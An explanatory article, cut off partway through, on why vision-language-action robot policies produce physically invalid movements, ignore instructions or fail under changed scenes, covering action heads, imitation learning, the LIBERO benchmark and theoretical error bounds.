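# Why robot policies make mistakes: hallucinated actions, sensitivity to changed surroundings and departures from instructions

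## How a robot policy turns images and words into movement

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It is one kind of policy, the robotics term for any rule, learned or programmed, that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. Researchers use VLAs mostly for manipulation, such as picking things up, opening drawers and folding laundry. VLAs sometimes output a movement that cannot work, such as a grasp through a solid object. They can also fail when somebody shifts the camera a little, and they sometimes carry out a task that nobody asked for.

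The name dates from July 2023, when Google announced a model called RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) recounts that RT-2's predecessor, PaLM-E, could only write commands in English, which a second, smaller model turned into motion. The RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to output the motion itself, as a string of numbers. In one demonstration, the researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, and it moved the can towards her photograph. She appeared nowhere in the robot data, so the model was using knowledge from the web to control the arm. Most robots in the boom that followed use this basic design, although general-purpose AI models can now control robots too.

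A handful of later models turn up in most of the experiments on failure:

- OpenVLA comes from Stanford, UC Berkeley and partner institutions. It has 7 billion parameters, and *OpenVLA* (2024) describes its training on 970,000 robot demonstrations.
- OpenVLA-OFT is a faster and more accurate adaptation of OpenVLA from Stanford, which Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) introduced in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*.
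- $\pi_0$ ("pi-zero") is the first VLA of the company Physical Intelligence, the subject of Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*.
- $\pi_{0.5}$ is its successor, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, tested in homes absent from its training data.
- GR00T N1 is NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, with 2.2 billion parameters, and *GR00T N1* (2025) sets out its design.
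- MolmoAct2 is a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) present in *MolmoAct2*.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types "put the bowl on the plate". The table holds a bowl, a plate, a stove, a small cabinet and a wine bottle.

The policy $\pi_0$ takes two or three camera images, the instruction, and the current angles of the robot's joints. It has to convert all of these into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A word such as "bowl" becomes one or a few tokens, and each token enters the network as a long list of numbers. An image encoder cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of the same length, so that text and image patches can form one sequence. In OpenVLA-OFT, each camera view yields 256 patches.

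The sequence then passes through a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. Its layers pass information between tokens, and there the model has to connect the word "bowl" to the patches that show the bowl. Linking a word in the instruction to the right object or place in the current image is called grounding. The architecture doesn't guarantee grounding, and training may instead produce another way of choosing actions that works just as well on the training examples.

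The VLA's action head then produces the numerical movement commands. Many action heads output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements, some or all of which the robot executes before it processes new images. $\pi_0$ generates 50 movements at a time, which takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. On arms that run at 20 commands per second, Black and colleagues executed 16 of the 50 movements, or 0.8 seconds' worth, before feeding in new images. On the faster robots, the interval was half a second. The arm cannot react to changes during that interval. If the bowl slides when a finger brushes it, the arm continues the motion planned for the bowl's old position until the next chunk can correct it.

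The cycle repeats until the bowl is on the plate or time runs out. $\pi_{0.5}$ adds a step before generating movements, in which it writes out a subtask such as "pick up the plate". It then generates movements from the images and that subtask, without the original request, so if the subtask is badly chosen, the arm still acts on it.

### Discrete tokens and flow matching

Action heads differ in how they turn the network's internal numbers into a movement. OpenVLA predicts movement the way a language model predicts text, one token at a time. Each command has seven parts: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening and closing it. For each part, the designers took the range that covers the middle 98% of the training data and divided it into 256 equal bins. If the range for sideways movement is −2 to +2 centimetres, for instance, each bin is about 0.16 millimetres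 wide. They then replaced the 256 least used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with these bins. This method needs no new components, but Kim and colleagues found that a single command takes a third of a second, which is too slow for chunks to be practical.

Flow matching starts from random noise and turns it into a movement through several small steps. In training, the software takes a demonstrated chunk $a$, draws noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes the two in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1. In the notation of Fang and colleagues:

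$$x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,a$$

The action head receives the mixture $x_t$, the proportion $t$, and the context $c$, which is the vision-language model's encoding of the images and the instruction. Its job is to predict $a-\epsilon$, the straight line from the noise to the demonstration, and training penalises the squared error of that prediction. When the robot is working there is no demonstration to aim at. The policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction $f$ in steps of size $\delta$:

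$$x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, f(x_t, t, c)$$

$\pi_0$ takes ten steps of 0.1, and GR00T N1 takes four steps. If one number in the chunk starts at −0.8 and the network predicts a direction of +1.0 at every step, $\pi_0$'s ten steps bring it to 0.2. Real predictions change between steps. Many demonstrated movements could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the network learns their average direction, which is vague at first and becomes definite as the noise decreases.

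Flow matching produces a chunk of finely graded movements at once, while the original OpenVLA generates one coarse command token by token. A token head can also give high probability to both "left" and "right" and almost none to the bins between them, whereas a flow-matching head has to stretch one continuous distribution of noise to cover both.

Not every model uses just one of these methods. OpenVLA-OFT uses neither and instead outputs a chunk of eight movements directly, in one pass. It is trained to minimise the distance between these movements and the demonstrated ones. Kim and colleagues found that this approach performed tasks as well as diffusion, a method closely related to flow matching. $\pi_{0.5}$ and MolmoAct2 train first with discrete action tokens, because these suit the way the language model is already trained, and then add a flow-matching head.

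### Learning by imitation

VLAs learn chiefly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements. For RT-2, by Lee's account, workers did this more than 130,000 times over 17 months, with 13 robots in three test kitchens. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives high probability to what the demonstrator did:

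$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)\sim D}\; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $D$ the set of demonstrations. This is the basic form of imitation learning, known as behavioural cloning.

The formula has no term for whether the bowl ended up on the plate or whether the arm hit the cabinet. A small error can move the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. In *LIBERO*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that one training method sometimes imitated the demonstrations most closely but still completed few tasks.

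The formula also doesn't require the policy to use the instruction. If the picture alone is enough to predict the demonstrator's next movement, using the words doesn't improve the score. Kim and colleagues describe a real-robot task, scooping a named ingredient into a bowl, in which the words may only become critical once the robot holds the spoon and has to choose what to scoop. On that robot, they saw policies rely on incidental visual cues and follow commands poorly. Liu and colleagues, working with much smaller networks, found that full task descriptions helped no more than bare task identifiers. A policy that has to tell ten tasks apart needs only a label for each. A policy can also learn little about when not to act from a dataset of people doing tasks.

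The vision-language model first learns from web data. The robot policy is then pretrained on a broad mixture of robot data, which for $\pi_0$ meant more than 10,000 hours from many kinds of robot. Finally, the pretrained policy is fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of demonstrations for a particular robot or job, which some papers call post-training. Fine-tuning $\pi_0$ took 5 hours of data for the simplest jobs and 100 or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues explain that both kinds of robot data are useful because polished demonstrations contain hardly any mistakes and so cannot teach recovery, while the messier pretraining data can.

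A test falls outside the training data when it includes something the demonstrations did not cover, such as a new bowl, a camera in a new place, or a request that never occurred in this scene, even if its objects and words are all familiar. This is a matter of degree and depends on the stage of training, since a kind of bowl that is common on the web may be missing from the fine-tuning set. Black and colleagues, who presented $\pi_{0.5}$ in 2025, observed that researchers still typically tested VLAs in surroundings that closely matched the training data. Their own model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, so such generalisation is possible. They attribute it to the variety of the data, most of which came from other robots and the web.

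### The LIBERO benchmark

Many experiments on VLA failures modify LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Liu and colleagues built it to study how robots learn one task after another. VLA researchers adopted it as a general test, usually with four suites of ten tasks each. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a later benchmark, lists all forty tasks.

| Suite | What differs between its tasks | Example |
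|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the bowl stands | Move the black bowl beside the ramekin onto the plate |
| Object | Which item to pick up | Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects | Put the bowl on the plate |
| Long | Everything, with several steps per task | Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it |

Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Researchers usually fine-tune a model on a suite and then test it on the same ten tasks, with objects in slightly different starting positions. In a sample scene file from Liu and colleagues, the bowl starts somewhere within a square five centimetres wide.

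The simulator tests logical conditions on the scene, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and ends the trial as a success once all of them hold. The success rate is the share of trials that meet all the conditions. It doesn't measure how the robot completed the task or, in a failed trial, what went wrong.

The suites also differ in how much a policy needs the instruction. All ten Goal tasks use the same objects in the same arrangement, so a policy cannot tell from the opening picture whether the bowl belongs on the plate, on the stove or on top of the cabinet. In the Spatial suite, the layout changes with the task, so a policy can identify the task from the picture alone.

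Kim and colleagues report average scores across the four suites of 76.5% for OpenVLA, 94.2% for $\pi_0$ and 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. Policies with such scores can still be fragile, as Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LIBERO-Plus*.

### Four errors with one bowl

Go back to the request to put the bowl on the plate, and suppose that it fails.

The robot may have misread the scene. It might mistake a ramekin for the bowl, or misjudge the bowl's position by a few centimetres, and everything it does next is based on that error.

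The policy may have pursued the wrong task. For example, the gripper picks up the bowl cleanly but puts it on the stove, because the bowl often went there in this kitchen during training. Similarly, when Fei and colleagues changed the object named in an instruction, the robots tended to continue with the original task.

The robot may have attempted the right task but moved badly. For example, its arm heads for the right bowl, but its fingers come down on the rim or its elbow hits the cabinet.

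A robot policy can also act when it should not. Asked to pick up a bowl when there is none on the table, it may pick up the cream cheese instead. It may also take one of two bowls without asking which one the person meant.

The cause of a robot policy's mistake is hard to identify just by watching the robot. If a gripper closes on empty air beside a bowl, the policy may have estimated the bowl's position wrongly, repeated a movement memorised from training, or located the bowl correctly but moved the gripper imprecisely. The respective remedies would be better vision, more varied demonstrations, and a better action head. Finding the cause takes an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

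### "Hallucination" and "misalignment"

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define an action hallucination as a generated movement that breaks a physical or environmental constraint, such as passing through a solid obstacle or bending a joint beyond its limit. Whether a movement counts depends on the real state of the world, not on what the network has encoded about it. Soh and Lim write $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)=1$ if movement $a$ is valid in state $s$ and 0 if it is not, and the hallucination rate is the probability that the policy generates a movement with value 0. A plan hallucination is a sequence of actions that breaks a constraint or does not reach the goal. If the goal is to put a bowl on a plate and the robot sets it on the stove, that is a plan hallucination even if every movement was valid.

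The older use of "hallucination" comes from language and vision-language models, where it means fluent output that does not match the facts or the picture. Its counterpart in robotics is acting on something that is not there. A robot told to fetch an absent bowl may make a smooth, physically valid reach for the spot where bowls used to stand, which is a hallucination only in this older sense. Another robot may locate the bowl correctly but generate a grasp that passes through its side, which is a hallucination in Soh and Lim's physical sense. "Action hallucination" always has that physical sense here.

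"Misalignment" here means only that a robot policy's behaviour departs from what the user wanted. For example, a policy is misaligned if it puts the bowl on the stove because most of its demonstrations ended there, when the user wanted the bowl somewhere else. In discussions of AI risk, the word often suggests a system that pursues aims of its own, but here it doesn't imply any hidden goal.

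## Mathematical results on why policies produce invalid or unrequested actions

Soh and Lim prove that a robot policy can generate invalid movements because of how its action head works, even if it has located every object exactly and understood the request. They assume perfect vision so that the action head receives every fact about the scene that matters to the task. Any error that remains must then come from generating the action.

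Soh and Lim also assume that the action head is continuous in its noise input, meaning that a tiny change in the random draw $z$ makes only a tiny change in the movement. Flow-matching and diffusion heads both have this property. They derive three limits from these assumptions, which they call the topological, precision and horizon barriers. Other researchers have worked out why a policy might ignore its instruction, and how small errors in imitation can grow into large ones.

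### The topological barrier: two ways around a bottle

If the wine bottle stands between the gripper and the bowl, the arm can pass the bottle on the left or the right, but every path in between hits it. The valid movements therefore form two separate groups.

If one noise draw makes the arm pass the bottle on the left and another makes it pass on the right, gradually changing the first draw into the second also changes the movement gradually. Somewhere in between, the movement passes on neither side and the arm hits the bottle. Noise values very close to that one also produce collisions, and a random draw has some chance of being one of them. A continuous head that ever uses both routes therefore has a hallucination rate above zero, and better training or more data cannot reduce it to exactly zero.

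How far above zero depends on two quantities. $W$ describes the gap: the groups lie at least $2W$ apart, and every movement within a distance $W$ of a group, but outside it, is invalid. $L$ describes the steepness of the head, meaning the most that the movement can change per unit of change in the noise. Soh and Lim write $\varepsilon$ for the ratio $W/L$. For $M$ groups and Gaussian noise, they show that the hallucination rate $H$ satisfies

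$$H \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\varepsilon\big)-p_i\Big]-q$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the noise falls within some radius of zero and produces a movement in group $i$. The tail term $q$ is the probability that the noise falls outside that radius, and the steepness limit $L$ only has to hold inside it. The function $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

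The proof uses the set of noise values that lead to a given group and a shell of thickness $\varepsilon$ around that set. Noise in the shell is too close to the set for the resulting movement to have crossed the whole gap, so the movement is invalid. A standard theorem about Gaussian distributions then gives the smallest possible probability of such a shell.

Now take two equally likely groups and ignore the tail term. Each group has probability $p=(1-H)/2$. Putting this into the bound gives

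$$1-2p \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\varepsilon\big)-2p$$

so $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\varepsilon)\le \tfrac12$, which means $p\le\Phi(-\varepsilon)$, and therefore

$$H \;\ge\; 1-2\,\Phi(-\varepsilon)$$

If the two routes are 10 centimetres apart, $W$ is 5 centimetres. If the head can shift the path by at most 50 centimetres per unit of noise, then $\varepsilon=0.1$ and at least 8% of the movements are invalid. The best possible head uses a single noise number, taking the left route when it is below −0.1 and the right route when it is above +0.1. Between those values, the path shifts from one route to the other and is invalid. A standard normal draw lands in that interval 8% of the time.

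A head ten times as steep would lower the minimum to 0.8%. The theorem thus rules out a rate of zero, but it doesn't imply a high rate. $L$ is the head's maximum steepness, so a head that is gentle almost everywhere but very abrupt at the point of decision has a large $L$ and a weak bound. Soh and Lim observe that designers usually want smoothness because it is associated with stable training and predictable motion, although here it increases the minimum error.

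A policy can avoid the problem by always passing on the left. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it leaves the policy without an alternative when something blocks the left side. A policy can also make the choice between routes discrete, either with a token head like OpenVLA's or with a high-level planner that picks a side before a continuous head generates the path. The theorem then no longer applies to the choice of route, but the planner has to choose an open route.

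OpenVLA-OFT uses no noise, so it produces one movement per situation and cannot represent two routes around an obstacle, but that movement can still be unsafe. If half the demonstrators passed a bottle on the left and half on the right, an action head trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of their movements, which runs straight into the bottle.

### Do trained policies keep both routes open?

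The topological barrier matters only if the policy uses more than one group of actions, and evidence suggests many policies don't. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow-based policies with regression policies, which predict a single action, on 28 benchmark tasks, using the same network architectures for both. They also examined situations chosen for their ambiguity. In one, a robot has to push a T-shaped block and is exactly on the block's axis of symmetry, so going left and going right are equally good. The flow policy's samples all went to one side. The samples also formed a single cluster in a simulated kitchen with several possible first subtasks and in a tool-hanging task just before insertion.

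Pan and colleagues then replaced the policy's random sample with the average of 64 samples. If the policy had been using two routes around an obstacle, averaging them would have sent the robot into it. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on the T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% in the kitchen and from 80% to 76% on tool hanging.

So the topological barrier probably explains few failures on these tasks. The policies had in effect learned one way of acting, an outcome that Soh and Lim's theory allows. The result may not apply to a general-purpose robot trained on many people's habits in many homes, where there can be several good ways to continue from the same situation. Pan and colleagues consider generative heads well suited to pretraining on many tasks.

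Whether the valid actions form separate groups also depends on the size of each action. If each action is a tiny change in the joint angles, the valid actions often form one connected group, since a robot half a metre from a bottle can safely move a millimetre in any direction. Soh and Lim point out that the separate groups return when the policy outputs longer action chunks, because a whole path has to pass the bottle on one side or the other. The groups can also return without chunks, because a small movement towards the middle may be safe but still lead the arm to a place from which it cannot finish in time.

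### The precision barrier: tight tolerances

Even with a single route, a movement can be invalid because it is slightly off. Soh and Lim give the example of a gripper that has to grasp a mug from the side. Seven numbers describe the grasp: two for horizontal position, one for height, and four for the gripper's orientation. The gripper may approach from any angle around the mug and at any height within a range, and these two choices determine all seven numbers of an ideal grasp. The ideal grasps therefore form a two-dimensional surface inside a seven-dimensional space, and the acceptable grasps form a thin layer around that surface, whose thickness is the tolerance $\delta$.

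In general, let the action have $d$ dimensions and the ideal surface $k$. The volume of the layer shrinks in proportion to $\delta^{\,d-k}$. If $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability density that the policy reaches inside the layer, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the surface, the success probability $S$ satisfies

$$S \;\le\; C\,\delta^{\,d-k}\,p_{\max}$$

For the mug, $d-k$ is 5, so halving the tolerance cuts the volume of acceptable grasps to about 1/32 of its original size. To keep the same guarantee, the policy has to become up to 32 times as concentrated. A policy whose outputs stay spread out will almost always miss when the tolerance is tight enough.

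Gaussian noise is spread out, so the action head has to do the concentrating. Soh and Lim show that there are only two ways to do it. The head can collapse the noise, squeezing a large region of it into a small region of actions. Or it can fold the noise, so that many separate regions of noise lead to the same actions. To keep the hallucination rate at or below $\eta$, the head must satisfy

$$N\,\sigma^{-d} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\eta}{C\,\rho}\;\delta^{-(d-k)}$$

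In this formula, $N$ is the largest number of noise values that produce the same action, and $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which the head stretches or shrinks any direction of the noise near the acceptable actions. The maximum density of the noise is $\rho$. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the right-hand side grows without limit unless $\eta$ approaches 1. So either $N$ grows (folding), $\sigma$ shrinks (collapse), or the policy hallucinates.

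An ideal flow-matching head is reversible, meaning that each action comes from exactly one noise value. This rules out folding, so collapse is the only option left. Flow matching's several small steps help with collapse because their effects multiply. If each of ten steps halves the distances between nearby points, together they shrink those distances by a factor of 1,024. Soh and Lim find that the minimum number of steps grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so each tenfold increase in precision adds the same number of steps.

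Collapse is the right behaviour for a policy that has to hit a narrow target. However, many different noise values then give nearly the same action, which makes it harder to improve the action further by optimising over the noise. Soh and Lim suggest leaving some of the precision to other parts of the robot. For example, a low-level controller or a touch sensor could correct a roughly right grasp on contact.

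Pan and colleagues' benchmark results are consistent with part of this account. Flow policies beat regression policies by more than 5% on only a handful of the 28 tasks, and those tasks required high precision. On tool hanging, flow policies averaged 78% and regression policies 58%. Pan and colleagues then removed variety from the demonstrations by collecting new ones from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, and flow still led, 72% to 64%. They attribute the advantage to computing the action in several steps, each with its own training signal, combined with adding noise during training. A simpler policy with two steps and no random sampling essentially matched flow.

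Soh and Lim cite these findings in support of their theory, but the findings match it only loosely. A regression policy puts its entire output on a single point, the most concentrated output possible, so the precision barrier doesn't apply to it. The regression policies still missed more often, presumably because the point was in the wrong place. Precise work requires concentrated output, but the policy must also learn where to concentrate it.

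### The horizon barrier: long tasks

A long task needs many actions in a row to go well. Soh and Lim call an action a progress action if it is physically valid and leaves the goal within reach in the steps that remain. Let $\gamma_t$ be the policy's highest probability of generating one, over all situations from which the goal is reachable in $t$ steps. For a task of $T$ steps,

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t$$

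If $\gamma_t$ is 0.99 at every step, the success rate over 100 steps is at most $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it is 0.999, the success rate is at most about 90%.

These figures already allow for recovery. If the gripper fumbles the bowl but has time to try again, the fumble counts as a progress action because the goal can still be achieved. The 1% consists of errors that make the goal unachievable, such as knocking the bowl off the table. If time limits are long and mistakes with the objects are easy to undo, a policy may therefore have a $\gamma_t$ very close to 1 even if it often looks clumsy.

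Action chunks reduce the number of decisions. A task of 100 movements takes ten decisions if the robot executes ten movements at a time. Each decision is harder, though, because all ten movements have to be right without new images. If decisions about single movements are right 99% of the time, ten in a row are right about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}\approx0.90$), so chunking helps only if a whole chunk succeeds more often than that. Soh and Lim expect chunks of intermediate length to work best. They also see this tradeoff as a reason for the common practice of predicting a long chunk but executing only the beginning of it.

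#### When checking candidate plans helps

A robot could also generate several complete plans, check each one in a simulator or with another model, and execute the first that passes. Whether this works depends on how common good plans are compared with the checker's mistakes.

Suppose a checker passes 90% of good plans and wrongly passes 1% of bad ones. In the 100-step task, 37% of the policy's plans are good at best. If the robot generates plans until one passes, about 2% of the plans it executes are bad, compared with 63% without the checker. If the task has 500 steps, only about 0.7% of the plans are good. The checker then passes more bad plans than good ones, and about 63% of the plans that pass are bad. Generating more plans doesn't help, because the checker can make a mistake on each new one.

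Soh and Lim prove a general version of this. If a planner keeps drawing from the same distribution, the number of attempts it needs to be sure of finding a good plan grows exponentially with the length of the task. After that many attempts, the checker's errors may leave no guarantee that the plan is good. If the planner instead learns from each rejection, so that every round increases the share of good plans by a constant factor, the number of rounds it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

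To get such a multiplication, the planner has to discard whole families of bad plans at once. A check on the first few movements might show that every plan that reaches in front of the bottle will hit it, so the planner can stop generating them. Checking in stages has a similar effect. Splitting the 500 steps into five stages of 100, each with its own check, leaves about a 9% chance that a bad stage gets through, provided that the checker judges a stage as reliably as a whole plan.

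Soh and Lim tested their theory only on toy problems. For the topological barrier, they trained small flow-matching and diffusion networks to generate points inside separate horizontal strips. The share of points that fell in the gaps rose roughly in line with the number of strips, and also rose with $W/L$. For the precision barrier, they treated the mug example as a purely geometric problem, and errors rose sharply as they tightened the tolerance. They did not measure $W$, $L$ or $\gamma_t$ for a full-size VLA, so the theory explains how such errors can arise but not what share of real failures each barrier causes. The theory also assumes perfect vision, so it leaves out the errors that real robots make when they misjudge positions or lose sight of objects.

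### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little in training

The three barriers concern whether a movement works, but a policy can also make a valid movement towards the wrong goal. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to show why ordinary training does little to prevent this.

Xu and colleagues start from an imbalance in the data. Each demonstration contains hundreds of images, each paired with its own movement, but only one instruction. Different instructions also tend to come with different scenes. If a drawer fills the picture, the instruction was probably to close it if it is open, or to open it if it is closed. They therefore assume that most images in the training data nearly determine the instruction.

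Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Write $v$ for the images, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. $H(\ell\mid v)$ is then the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the images are known, and the assumption is that it is at most some small number $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the $\varepsilon$ of the topological barrier). The information that the instruction adds about the action, beyond what the images already give, is

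$$I(a;\ell\mid v) \;=\; H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell) \;=\; H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so $I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)\le\varepsilon$. Under the usual training objective, the best possible loss for a policy that uses images and words is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$, and the best possible loss for one that uses images alone is $H(a\mid v)$. Therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{images and words}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{images only}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{images and words}}+\varepsilon$$

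In other words, a policy that ignores every instruction can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score.

Take a kitchen scene in which 98% of the demonstrations put the bowl on the stove and 2% put it on the plate. The uncertainty about the instruction is

$$-0.98\log_2 0.98-0.02\log_2 0.02\;\approx\;0.14\text{ bits}$$

so the words can improve the prediction of the movement by at most 0.14 bits on average. With an even split, they could be worth a full bit.

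The loss is small only because the training data contain so few requests for the plate. The best policy that ignores instructions would go to the stove 98% of the time, so a user who wants the bowl on the plate would get it there in 2% of trials. If users asked for the stove and the plate equally often, half of all requests would fail, despite the policy's nearly perfect training score. This is a scene shortcut, in which the policy does the task that training associated with a scene, regardless of the instruction.

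Likewise, in LIBERO's Spatial suite, the instruction can add almost no information to the image. In the Goal suite, where ten tasks share the same opening image, the instruction adds up to $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits at the start, but much less a second later, once the arm is visibly moving toward the bowl or the bottle. Averaged over all the images in a demonstration, even the Goal suite gives the policy only a modest incentive to use the instruction.

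Rewording the instructions doesn't change this. If a data collector writes each request in ten different ways, the instruction becomes harder to guess from the picture, and $H(\ell\mid v)$ goes up. But all ten wordings call for the same movement, so the words carry no more information about the action than before. The words become useful when the data includes demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene.

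The bound shows that a policy can take the shortcut of ignoring the words with little loss in score, but it doesn't show that any particular policy does so. In the kitchen example, a policy that uses the words still scores 0.14 bits better, so training that reached the true optimum would produce a policy that uses them. Xu and colleagues argue that real training tends towards the solution without words because it is simpler and because the action head starts from random values. That is plausible, but they don't prove it. The vision-language model already connects words with objects before robot training, which might make using the words easier than Xu and colleagues suppose. Only tests that change the instruction in a familiar scene can settle whether a policy has taken the shortcut. The training method that Xu and colleagues built on their analysis is one attempt to prevent it.

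### Compounding error in imitation learning

The horizon barrier takes as given the policy's chance of a useful action at each step. In imitation learning, that chance can fall during a task, because each small error moves the arm further from anything the demonstrators did.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell quantified this in 2010. Suppose a policy disagrees with the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$ in situations that the demonstrator visits. After its first mistake, the policy may be in an unfamiliar situation and get everything wrong from then on. The first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and lead to up to $T$ mistakes in total, so the expected number of mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$, compared with about $T\epsilon$ if mistakes didn't affect later steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note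 in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the number of mistakes does grow this fast in some problems.

They also proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy controls the robot while the software records the situations it gets into. An expert labels each situation with the correct action, the new examples join the dataset, and the policy trains again on the whole dataset. After enough rounds, the policy has learned from its own typical mistakes. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost of finishing the task under expert control, the expected extra cost is roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself visits. Where an expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The drawback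 is that the expert has to stay available throughout training.

#### Is the quadratic growth real?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Older analyses counted the steps at which the policy disagreed with the expert. Foster and colleagues instead analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which is lower when the policy gives the expert's actions higher probability, and measured how well the policy reproduces whole demonstrations. They found that if the total reward for a task has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the task's length. If reward accumulates at every step, the number grows in proportion to the length, rather than to its square as in the older analysis.

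These results assume that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, that the same network is used at every step, as in VLAs, and that its complexity does not grow with the length of the task. The favourable rates also assume an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. For experts who vary, as human demonstrators do, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when reward accumulates at every step, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not increase as they lengthened the task.

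Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion for robots. The reassuring analysis requires the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is possible when the actions are words or button presses. But a robot that should move 3 centimetres will move 2.99 or 3.01, so by that standard it is wrong at every step, however accurate it becomes. Dividing the movements into bins, as OpenVLA does, makes exact matches possible again but introduces rounding errors, which can also grow.

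Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which the error during execution is larger than the error on the demonstrations by a factor of at least about $1.05^{T}$ after $T$ steps, until the execution error reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps that factor is about 130. This happens even though the demonstrator moves smoothly and the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody is. If disturbances can grow when nobody corrects them, the factor becomes $2^{T}$, and no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid it in the worst case.

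A demonstrator who never strays off course doesn't show the policy how to return. In a simplified version, suppose the arm is off course by $x$. On one possible robot, the next deviation will be $1.1x$ plus the policy's correction. On another, it will be $-1.1x$ plus the correction. The demonstrations look the same on both robots because the demonstrator's deviation is always zero. A correction of $-0.5x$ reduces the deviation to $0.6x$ on the first robot but increases it to $1.6x$, in the opposite direction, on the second. Any correction proportional to $x$ fails on at least one of them. The actual proof uses a pair of two-dimensional systems in which doing nothing would be safe, but imitating the demonstrator forces the policy to react in ways that are stable on only one of the two.

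These are worst cases, and the walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments evidently wasn't one of them, although it also has continuous actions. The $1.05^T$ result also covers only policies that are smooth, have no memory, and add the same kind of randomness in every situation. Most VLAs don't fit that description, since they output chunks of actions, and flow matching can produce different randomness in different situations. When Simchowitz and colleagues ran several methods on their constructed system, ordinary imitation did badly, and its performance in execution worsened even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy did better, and adding action chunks stopped the exponential growth in error.

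Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that this benefit of chunks is general, provided that disturbances die away on their own and the chunks are long enough. During a chunk, the policy doesn't react to its own errors, so it cannot amplify them, and the system has time to settle. They argue that many robot arms meet the first condition. A policy often outputs a target position for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller then pulls the arm towards that target, which removes small disturbances.

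For systems that don't settle by themselves, Zhang and colleagues proved that adding random noise to the expert's movements during some of the demonstrations also prevents errors from growing exponentially. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the data include the expert's corrections. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require an expert to be available while the policy trains. The messier demonstrations in $\pi_0$'s pretraining data serve a similar purpose.

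A position controller stabilises only the arm. If the fingers come down a centimetre too far to one side and tip the bowl over, the controller will still bring the gripper to its target, but the bowl will stay on its side. The guarantee for chunks may therefore not hold for contact with loose objects, and the policy depends more on training data that includes such accidents and recoveries from them.

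## Simulation experiments that change the scene

In a simulator, a researcher can run the same task twice and change only one thing, such as the lighting, the camera or the position of a bowl. Researchers call this a perturbation. If the success rate drops, the change caused the drop, although finding out how may take further tests. THE COLOSSEUM (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark of this kind. Most of the recent evidence comes from altered versions of LIBERO, a benchmark on which many VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time in its original form.

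### Seven changes in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues took ten models already fine-tuned on LIBERO and tested them, without further training, on scenes with seven kinds of change:

- Camera: they moved the external camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.
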